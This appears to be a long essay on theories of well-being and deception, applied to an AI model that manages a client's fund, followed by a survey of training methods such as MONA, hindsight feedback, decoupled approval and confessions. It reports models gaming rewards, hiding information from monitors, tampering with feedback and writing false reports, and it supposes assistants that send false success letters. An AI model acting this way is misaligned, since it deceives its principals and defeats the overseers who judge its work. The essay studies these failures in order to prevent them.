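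Heathwood objects that the restriction excludes too much. Many people want their team to win as strongly as they want things for themselves, and a win seems good for them. The restriction may also include too much. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* describes an author in a repressive country whose friend smuggles his manuscript abroad. The book is a great success there, but he never finds out. His desire for readers is about his own life, so the restriction allows it to count, but the paper argues that anyone who denies that Parfit benefits from the stranger's recovery should also deny that the author benefits.

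### After death

Parfit accepts that events after his death can make his life worse, as when his mistakes as a parent ruin his children's lives only once he is dead. He argues that anyone who agrees that the exile's ignorance makes no difference should say the same about death, because death only adds a guarantee that he will never know.

Mark Overvold had earlier proposed counting only desires that can be fulfilled only while the person exists, which rules out benefits after death. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* reaches a similar result from the timing of benefits. It argues that people benefit only while they both want something and have it, so the dead, who want nothing, can't benefit.

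Suppose the owner tells her assistant to keep the fund for her children after she dies. If the assistant counts only what she can experience, it has a reason to promise this, because the promise comforts her, but no reason to keep the promise once she is dead. Anyone who leaves money in trust relies on the trustee not to reason this way. The trustee doesn't need a view about whether the dead can benefit, because the owner, while alive, said what she wanted done.

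### Present awareness

*Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* also defends the last theory in the table, on which you benefit from something only while you want it, have it and are aware of both. In one argument, you are offered a dollar to forget that all your desires have come true. If awareness added nothing, you should gladly take the dollar, but most people wouldn't.

A rival explanation is that people usually want to know whether they have what they want. On this view, if the number of atoms is prime, the person who wants it to be prime has that desire satisfied, but his desire to know is frustrated. The paper objects that he would then be better off in a universe with a prime number of atoms than in one without, even if he knew nothing about the number in either. It also describes a dog that wants its owner home while she is hiding in the bathroom. The dog has no concept of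 knowledge, so it can't want to know whether she is home, but it seems no better off until it finds her.

The rival explanation is more useful for an assistant that serves people. Someone who wants to know how her fund is doing wants to hear about failures too, so an assistant that serves her preferences has a reason to report them.

The awareness theory also has trouble with ordinary satisfactions. The paper treats awareness as conscious, and nobody can keep more than a few things in mind at once. Taken strictly, the theory implies that a sound fund does not in itself benefit its owner while she is thinking about something else, so an assistant that followed the theory would keep interrupting her with reminders.

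### Better-informed preferences

*The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Murphy 1999) reports that defenders of desire theories had apparently agreed that what counts is what a person would want under better conditions, not what she actually wants. This explains why the owner's desire for shares in a failing mine doesn't count if she wants them because someone lied to her about the mine.

It is hard to decide how much better the conditions have to be. One standard, from Richard Brandt, is that she knows all the relevant facts and makes no logical error. Griffin tests it with John Rawls's example of a man whose aim in life is to count the blades of grass in various lawns. The man knows that the results are useless and interest nobody, but he still wants to count. Griffin doubts that satisfying this desire improves his life, except by sparing him frustration. Parfit adds the worse example of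 a person who knows all the facts and would most like to cause other people as much pain as he can without being caught.

A stricter standard would count only desires that people form with a proper appreciation of what they want. Griffin points out that this shifts importance from the person's desire to the value of what they desire. An assistant that applied this standard could refuse to pay for the grass-counter's travel while claiming to serve his preferences. It could also decide that an owner who properly appreciated what she wanted would rather not hear about her losses, and she would have no way to contradict it.

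None of these restrictions stops an assistant from creating desires that are easy to satisfy. Parfit describes a drug that gives you a very strong desire each morning for another injection. You have ample supplies, and the injection is neither pleasant nor painful. If we add up satisfied desires, the drug improves your life enormously. Parfit answers by counting only *global* preferences, which are about your whole life or a part of it considered as a whole, such as the preference not to be an addict. Heathwood replies that you could consider each injection as a whole too. He also doubts that anyone could strongly want something, know she was getting it and feel no pleasure. He thinks that if the injections were pleasant, the habit would be much like wanting coffee every morning.

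### Pleasure in what is true

Other philosophers keep pleasure at the center of well-being but require some connection to the facts. Feldman's truth-adjusted hedonism gives false pleasures less weight. *Veridical Enjoyment* (2005) counts only enjoyment of what is actually true, although its author later doubted the view. Parfit ends with a composite theory on which enjoyment and goods such as knowledge and love have little value separately, but having both together is good for someone.

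How strongly these theories favor honesty depends on how much they discount false pleasure. Suppose the fund's owner feels 10 units of pleasure when bank records prove that the fund is sound, 9 when she has only a cheerful letter, and 0 when she learns of a failure. As before, diligent work succeeds seven times in ten and neglect twice in ten.

| Policy | False pleasure counts fully | Counts half | Counts for nothing |
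|---|---|---|---|
| Diligent and truthful, with records | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Diligent, always reports success | 9 | 7.65 | 6.3 |
| Negligent, always reports success | 9 | 5.4 | 1.8 |

If false pleasure counts half as much as true pleasure, the assistant does the work but hides its failures. Honesty scores higher only if false pleasure counts for less than about 26 percent of true pleasure. Even when false pleasure counts for nothing, honesty scores higher here only because the records make the owner surer of good news. Without the records, honest reports would also score 6.3.

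*Veridical Enjoyment* treats suffering the same way, so pain counts only if it reflects how things are. Oddly, this means that if the assistant frightened the owner by falsely reporting that her money was gone, her distress wouldn't count against the assistant. Discounting false pleasure seems reasonable, but a groundless fear feels as bad as a justified one, and most people would want an assistant to relieve it.

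### The case for experience

A hedonist can object that all these restrictions are attempts to repair a mistake. On this view, the owner loses nothing if deception never changes how her life feels, now or later, and the cases of the stranger, the atoms and the twenty-fifth century need no special treatment. Bramble attributes the view's appeal to the feeling that something with no effect on a person's experiences doesn't touch her in the way that a benefit or harm must.

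Hedonists can also accept that people want the truth. Hawkins says she wouldn't enter the experience machine because she would never learn what happened to the people she loves, and that she would want to know this whether or not it was good for her. She doesn't side with the hedonists, but her example shows that people can sincerely prefer reality for reasons other than their own good.

Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, tries to reconcile the two theories by arguing that pleasure is the subjective satisfaction of desire, so that the most plausible form of each is the same. On this view, believing that you have what you want is enough to make you better off. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* objects that it would then be irrational to work for something whenever it was easier to convince yourself that you already had it. Similarly, an assistant that aims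 at the outcome as its principal judges it has reason to change the principal's beliefs whenever that is easier than doing the work.

If hedonism is true, the deception doesn't make the perfectly deceived owner worse off. But she still doesn't know about it and hasn't chosen it, and the assistant may not have been doing what she hired it to do.

### Virtual worlds and personal universes

In *Reality+*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2022) argues that virtual objects are real digital objects with real effects, so living in a virtual world does not mean living in an illusion. If someone has spent her whole life in a simulation and believes there is milk in her fridge, her belief is about digital milk, and it can be true. He also distinguishes virtual reality from Nozick's machine, because people in a virtual world can know where they are, make their own choices and meet other real people.

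If Chalmers is right, a principal who knowingly moves into a virtual world need not be deceived about anything. But if her assistant moved her in her sleep to a perfect copy of her town, she would wrongly think she was dealing with the bank where she had put her money, however real the copy was. Even if a virtual world is real, the assistant can still lie to her about what is in it, for example by telling her that an empty virtual bank account has money in it.

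Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Personal Universes*, proposes resolving conflicts between people's values by giving each person her own simulated universe that suits her. This would avoid having to combine everyone's preferences into a single goal for an AI, which may be impossible. He assumes that the AI can find out what each person wants.

Giving each person a simulated copy of what they want works for preferences about their own surroundings and activities. If two sisters both want to live in their late parents' house, each can have a copy. But if each wants the actual house, copies don't resolve the conflict. The sisters may agree to accept copies as a compromise. If the AI hides from them that the houses are copies, it has only deceived them both. Preferences about other people are even harder to satisfy this way, since simulating a recovery would not cure the sick stranger in Parfit's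 example.

### What she wants and what she has authorized

An AI needs to distinguish what is good for a principal, what she prefers and what she has authorized, even though the three often coincide. Heathwood gives an example in which the first two differ. A billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, along with a pill that will gradually make you want them. You would end up with far more of what you then wanted. Heathwood thinks the new life would be better for you, but he would refuse it himself and doesn't think refusing would be irrational.

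Some people would gladly enter the experience machine, and Bramble reports that we tend to think they are making a mistake and would miss out on something. If that is right, the illusion is bad for them even though they prefer it.

Authorization is different again, because it is something a person does. An assistant may correctly infer from a principal's behavior that she would rather not hear bad news, but she still hasn't asked it to keep quiet. She can also authorize things she doesn't want, for example by agreeing to terms she hasn't read.

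| Case | Good for her? | Does she prefer it? | Has she authorized it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger she cares about recovers | Probably not | Yes | Only if she asked for help |
| Her assistant slips her the billionaire's pill | Heathwood would say yes | No | No |
| A comforting lie that she never discovers | Yes, if hedonism is true | Usually not | No |
| Silence about losses, which the assistant guesses she wants | Disputed | Perhaps | No |
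| Silence about losses, at her informed request | Disputed | Yes | Yes |

### Asking for an illusion

Suppose the owner is dying and asks her assistant for a simulated year at the seaside with her late husband. She knows the simulation won't bring him back, so providing it deceives her no more than showing her a film would. Her wish is about her own experience, but it is still world-directed, because she wants to actually have that experience. An assistant that merely convinced her she had already had it would not have done what she asked.

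The same holds if she asks for silence about small losses, since she knows what the silence might mean. The assistant can follow her instructions by not mentioning such a loss, but it goes beyond them if it tells her there was no loss.

A request for simulated experiences is harder to honor without deception if the person will forget making it. In Nozick's later version of the experience machine, people don't remember having plugged in. The user knows what she is choosing beforehand, but once inside she believes that her surroundings are real, and the AI that runs the machine maintains that belief. Under Ward and colleagues' causal definition, the AI is deceiving her if the belief affects what she decides. Her earlier consent may justify the deception, but her beliefs are still false, and she can't withdraw consent she doesn't remember giving. Before entering, she could limit the risk by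 setting an end date or by naming someone outside who can stop the illusion if circumstances change.

Her consent doesn't cover other people. If her children depend on the fund, she can ask not to hear that it has failed, but that doesn't entitle the assistant to mislead them. Her request also has to be informed. An assistant scored on her contentment has a reason to obtain such requests, for instance by exaggerating how unbearable the truth would be. If it gets her consent that way, it has already deceived her without her agreement.

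## Training methods that weaken the incentive to deceive

A false letter about the reserve fund raises the assistant's score by a particular route. The owner reads the letter, her beliefs change, she gives a better rating, and training reinforces whatever led to that rating. Researchers have proposed changes to each part of this route, including when she gives the rating, what she rates and which effects of an action count toward the score. (A developer can also leave the ratings alone and correct for what she couldn't see, as Lang and colleagues proposed, but only with a good model of her beliefs.)

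### Rating after the consequences

One option is to ask for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS*, using a simulated shop much like the one in their *Machine Bullshit*. They call a rating at the end of a conversation *foresight* feedback, because the customer has to predict how her purchase will turn out. The chatbot can influence that prediction. She gives *hindsight* feedback after she has seen the result.

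Real results can take months and may harm people, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and chooses one of three products or none. A language model, the *world model*, then predicts what happens, such as whether the television she bought has the resolution she needed. Another language model, the evaluator, sees these results and picks the better of two interactions. The developer trains the chatbot on these choices, as in ordinary RLHF. The world model has to ignore what the chatbot told the customer. Its predictions may still be wrong, but the chatbot can't make them more favorable by exaggerating.

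The study scores true utility as 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks what she needs. Otherwise, it is the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price she paid. Training Llama-2-7B on immediate ratings produced an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. Training with simulated hindsight lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised true utility to 0.18. That test used the much larger Llama-3.1-70B as the world model. When Llama-2-7B served as its own world model, true utility still reached 0.12.

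Liang and colleagues had 200 people shop with the help of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the chatbot right after deciding, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirements.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after deciding, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction in hindsight, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
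| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot.

For the reserve fund, hindsight feedback would mean that the owner rates the assistant in January, after she receives her bank statement. The assistant would then no longer gain by covering up neglect, but a diligent assistant would lose nothing by hiding its failures unless she also punished the lie. The same is true of any lie she is sure to discover before she judges. The shop is different because a lie there can lead the customer to buy the wrong product, which lowers the rating she gives.

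An assistant can still exploit anything that is revealed only after the rating. Liang and colleagues prove that the resulting error shrinks as the evaluator sees further ahead. If each step is worth between 0 and 1, and that value falls by a tenth with each step of delay, then seeing 20 steps ahead leaves an error of at most 0.9²¹/0.1, or about 1.1, when comparing two policies whose total value could be as high as 10. The bound doesn't cover failures that happen within those steps but stay hidden.

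In the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing further, so a chatbot that wrongly talked them out of a suitable product would have escaped blame. The simulated shop also had a complete table of product features. A simulator for the fund would need bank records from an independent source, because an assistant that supplied the records could falsify them.

### Approving each step in advance

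Rewarding outcomes can also teach an AI to prepare a deception over several steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to prevent this by never letting later results affect the reward for an earlier action. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval." Ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action that leads to the highest total of present and future rewards. MONA favors the action with the highest

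immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. An AI trained this way can still carry out long plans, but it learns them from the overseer's judgment of each step.

Suppose that in March the assistant persuades the owner to turn off the bank's alerts, and in December it sends her a false letter that she can no longer check. In ordinary reinforcement learning, her high rating in December also reinforces what the assistant did in March. With MONA, persuading her earns only the approval she gives it in March, so the assistant isn't rewarded for making the later deception easier. MONA doesn't remove the incentive to send the letter, because that is a single step and she will still reward it if she believes it.

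Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model. In one task, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided each case from the rewritten text alone. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described the same income and expenses favorably for a Welsh applicant and with concern for an English one, and so made better decisions than it could have without knowing the nationality. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without that information.

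In another task, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote a program that had to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write trivial tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests. The third experiment used a small grid world where an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole in view of a camera. An ordinarily trained agent used one of the blocks to obstruct the camera so that it could score twice, and the MONA agent did not.

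Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval in the loan task on outcomes, by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scoring its decision. The model again learned to pass along the applicant's nationality. They take this as a warning about hindsight feedback. This is compatible with the shop results, because the shop involved a short conversation and one purchase, with little opportunity to prepare anything.

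MONA can't prevent sycophancy, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, because a flattering answer takes only a single step. It still leaves the AI with a reason to make the overseer think an action will turn out well. It also lowers performance when the overseer can't understand the best plan. They give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, which they think developers can still monitor in other ways.

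### Rating an action other than the one taken

Another weakness of approval given after an action is that the action may have corrupted the approval. In *decoupled approval*, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks for feedback on the other, and training changes only how likely it is to choose the action it asked about. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) prove in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* that this removes the incentive to tamper if tampering shifts the feedback on every action by the same amount.

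Suppose the assistant is equally likely to work or to tamper with its ratings. The owner rates work 7 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the system records. If she rates the action the assistant took, work gets 7 and tampering gets 10. With decoupled approval, she rates an action picked independently of the one the assistant takes. The assistant therefore tampers half the time whichever action she is rating, which adds an average of 5 to both ratings. Work then averages 12 and tampering averages 5, which is the correct difference of 7.

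Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples and could push two blocks. The distance between the blocks recorded the feedback.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
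| Feedback that the agent can't change | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the second row learned to evade the detector by moving each block a little at a time. Uesato and colleagues tried two learning algorithms, and the approval figures come from one of them. With the other, decoupling reduced tampering from 26 to 12 percent. All of the approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, not from people.

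Decoupling would protect the fund's owner from a letter that put her in a good mood, because she would then approve of every proposal a little more. It wouldn't protect her from a letter claiming that the fund does best when nobody touches it, because that letter would raise her approval of neglect in particular and change how it compares with other proposals. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of corruption violate their assumption.

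### Ignoring effects that pass through beliefs

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, treat decoupled approval as a special case of a more general method. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is easy to manipulate and hard to specify a reward for. A person's political beliefs may be an example. Their method trains the agent only on the effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part.

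For the fund, we can draw a diagram with four points: the assistant's action, the fund's condition, the owner's beliefs and the score. One arrow runs from the action to the fund and another from the fund to the score. The action also has an arrow to her beliefs, through the letters, and her beliefs have one to the score. A last arrow runs from the fund to her beliefs, since she may notice what happens to it. A *path-specific objective* cuts both arrows that lead into her beliefs. The assistant then chooses the action *a* with the highest expected value of

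*U*(*F*ₐ, *B*₀),

where *U* is the score, *F*ₐ is the fund's condition after *a*, and *B*₀ is what she would have believed if the assistant had taken some default action instead.

Suppose half the score is the fund's real value, certified by the bank, and half is the value the owner expects it to have. As before, she has a credence of 0.9 in any report of success, and the assistant has no records to attach. By default the assistant sends no letter, which leaves her credence at 0.7.

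| Policy | Ordinary score | Score with the default belief |
|---|---|---|
| Diligent and truthful | 6.65 | 7 |
| Diligent, always reports success | 8 | 7 |
| Negligent, always reports success | 5.5 | 4.5 |

False reports of success no longer raise the assistant's score, but neither do true ones, so the assistant has no reason to keep the owner informed. The method also depends on the bank's half of the score. If the owner's opinion were the whole score, the assistant's actions could affect it only through her beliefs, and removing that influence would leave the assistant no reason to work.

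The designer also has to predict what the owner would have believed by default. Farquhar and colleagues show that experiments alone can't establish effects of this kind over more than one time step, so the designer needs a good simulation or further assumptions.

In the simplest example, an agent is hurrying to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way, but if the person has already fallen in for some other reason, it takes the short path. Similarly, an assistant trained this way wouldn't create a false belief for its own benefit, but it might exploit one that its principal already had.

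An AI might also mislead people without gaining by it. In a simulation of a system that recommends articles, users became more interested in whatever it showed them. A path-specific objective slowed this change in their tastes with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some change. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say the method is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that unmotivated side effects are unlikely to do harm. People's beliefs may not be stable if a language model writes most of their letters and has picked up a cheerful tone in training.

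### Asking the model what it knows

We could also try to train the assistant to answer truthfully when someone asks about the fund, rather than change how it earns its score. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed this problem in 2021 under the name *eliciting latent knowledge*. They worried that training could produce either of two models. A *direct translator* reports what it internally represents as true, while a *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the evidence available to them.

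Suppose the developer trains the assistant on questions about years in which the owner had accurate bank statements. The direct translator and the human simulator give the same correct answers. Then a forged statement arrives, which the assistant can recognize as forged but the owner can't. The direct translator answers that the fund has failed, while the human simulator answers that it is sound. Solving the problem would therefore prevent false answers even when all the documents supported them.

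Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer *truthful* if it is true and *honest* if it is what the AI considers most probable. For a capable enough AI with enough information, truthful and honest answers are the same, so rewarding correct answers looks like a good way to train honesty.

They then prove two negative results. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, an AI that performs optimally has to reproduce them, so it ends up simulating the evaluator. The assistant that learned from the owner's mistaken labels had the same problem. The second result holds even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training. If she would make mistakes in other situations, and the training method does not select among the AIs that perform optimally in training, the method may produce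 one that simulates her.

The second result establishes only what may happen, without giving a probability. It also applies only to methods that judge the AI by its behavior, so a method that examined the model's internal activity might avoid it. The probe that Wen and colleagues tried had little success, but other probes have recovered information about what is true. Friedl and colleagues don't offer a solution, and they also assume that the AI and the people questioning it divide up the world in the same way, which leaves out cases like the ghosts.

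Work on language models has so far produced partial methods. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies that fit a female user but denied knowing her gender. The researchers then tested ways for another model to discover the secret. Writing the opening words of the model's answer and letting it continue worked best. But the researchers had planted the secrets and could check the guesses, while the fund's owner may not know there is anything to look for.

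*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling the model during training how good the oversight is, then asking it at deployment to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. An assistant might see examples judged by an owner who read only the letter, by an owner with bank statements, and by an auditor. The hope is that the model already has some idea of what a perfect judge would say. But it could extrapolate wrongly from the examples and imagine a more diligent auditor who is still fooled by the same forgery.

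### Rewarding a confession separately

A model that has cheated on a task usually has a reason to hide it, because admitting it would lower the reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove this reason. After answering, the model is prompted to write a confession, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the original answer.

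OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It added false word counts to its sentences, then admitted in its confession that it hadn't met the requirement. Averaged over the tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess 4.4 percent of the time. From OpenAI's wording, this seems to be a share of all answers, including those with nothing to confess, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher.

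The confession's reward also comes from a judge, so the model might learn to write convincing false confessions. OpenAI tested this by using a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the judge with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI thinks this happened because telling the truth with supporting evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that gets past the judge. This might stop being true for a more capable model, or when the judge can't check the evidence.

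In the fund example, the assistant could still send the owner a false letter and then confess to the developer that the balance was zero. The confession would help only if someone read it and told the owner. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, trained agents to call a reporting tool when they covertly misbehaved, which reduced undetected successful attacks by GPT-4.1 from 56 to 6 percent. Neither method catches an assistant that doesn't know it has done anything wrong. OpenAI found that this explained most missed confessions, and it would also apply to the assistant that reads only the encouraging bank statements.

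### What the methods cost

| Method | Tested on | Main cost | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated hindsight | Language models, with 200 human users | Simulating consequences for each rating | The prediction of what users will do and what will follow |
| MONA | Language models in two-step tasks, and a grid world | Good plans that the overseer can't follow | The overseer's judgment of each step |
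| Decoupled approval | A simulated 3D world | Feedback on actions the agent may not take | The same judgment, and tampering that affects all ratings equally |
| Path-specific objectives | Small simulations | Less reason to inform the principal | The prediction of what she would otherwise have believed |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Theorems, and language models with planted secrets | No general method exists yet | A way to tell honest answers from believable ones |
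| Confessions | GPT-5 Thinking | A second output and a second judge | Truth being easier to tell than a convincing lie |

Hindsight feedback based on real outcomes depends least on anyone's predictions, but it is slow. The fund's owner could give only one informed rating a year, and the developer might have replaced the model by then. Ratings from a single session are easy to collect and optimize, as *Position* (2026) points out, and product incentives add to the pressure to use them. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) finds that alignment training still relies heavily on judgments of individual responses as people receive them. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) warns that such judgments can mislead when the consequences come later. Simulation avoids the wait, but the developer needs a model that predicts both the world and the user. MONA's approval can also take a lot of work, since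 Farquhar, Varma and colleagues suggest that an overseer might set up a prediction market or a whole research project to evaluate a step.

Some of these methods can work together. For example, the owner could rate the assistant after seeing the bank's statement, and the developer could separately reward it for confessing. Hindsight and MONA are harder to combine, because hindsight makes the reward depend on what happened, which MONA rules out. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues think MONA will be safer for AI that far surpasses people, with other methods to deal with flattery. For a shopping assistant whose advice leads to one purchase that the customer can inspect, hindsight seems the better choice. The case for approving each step is stronger for an assistant that manages a fund for years, because it has time to influence the evidence the fund's owner will later use to judge it, provided the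 owner understands the steps she approves.
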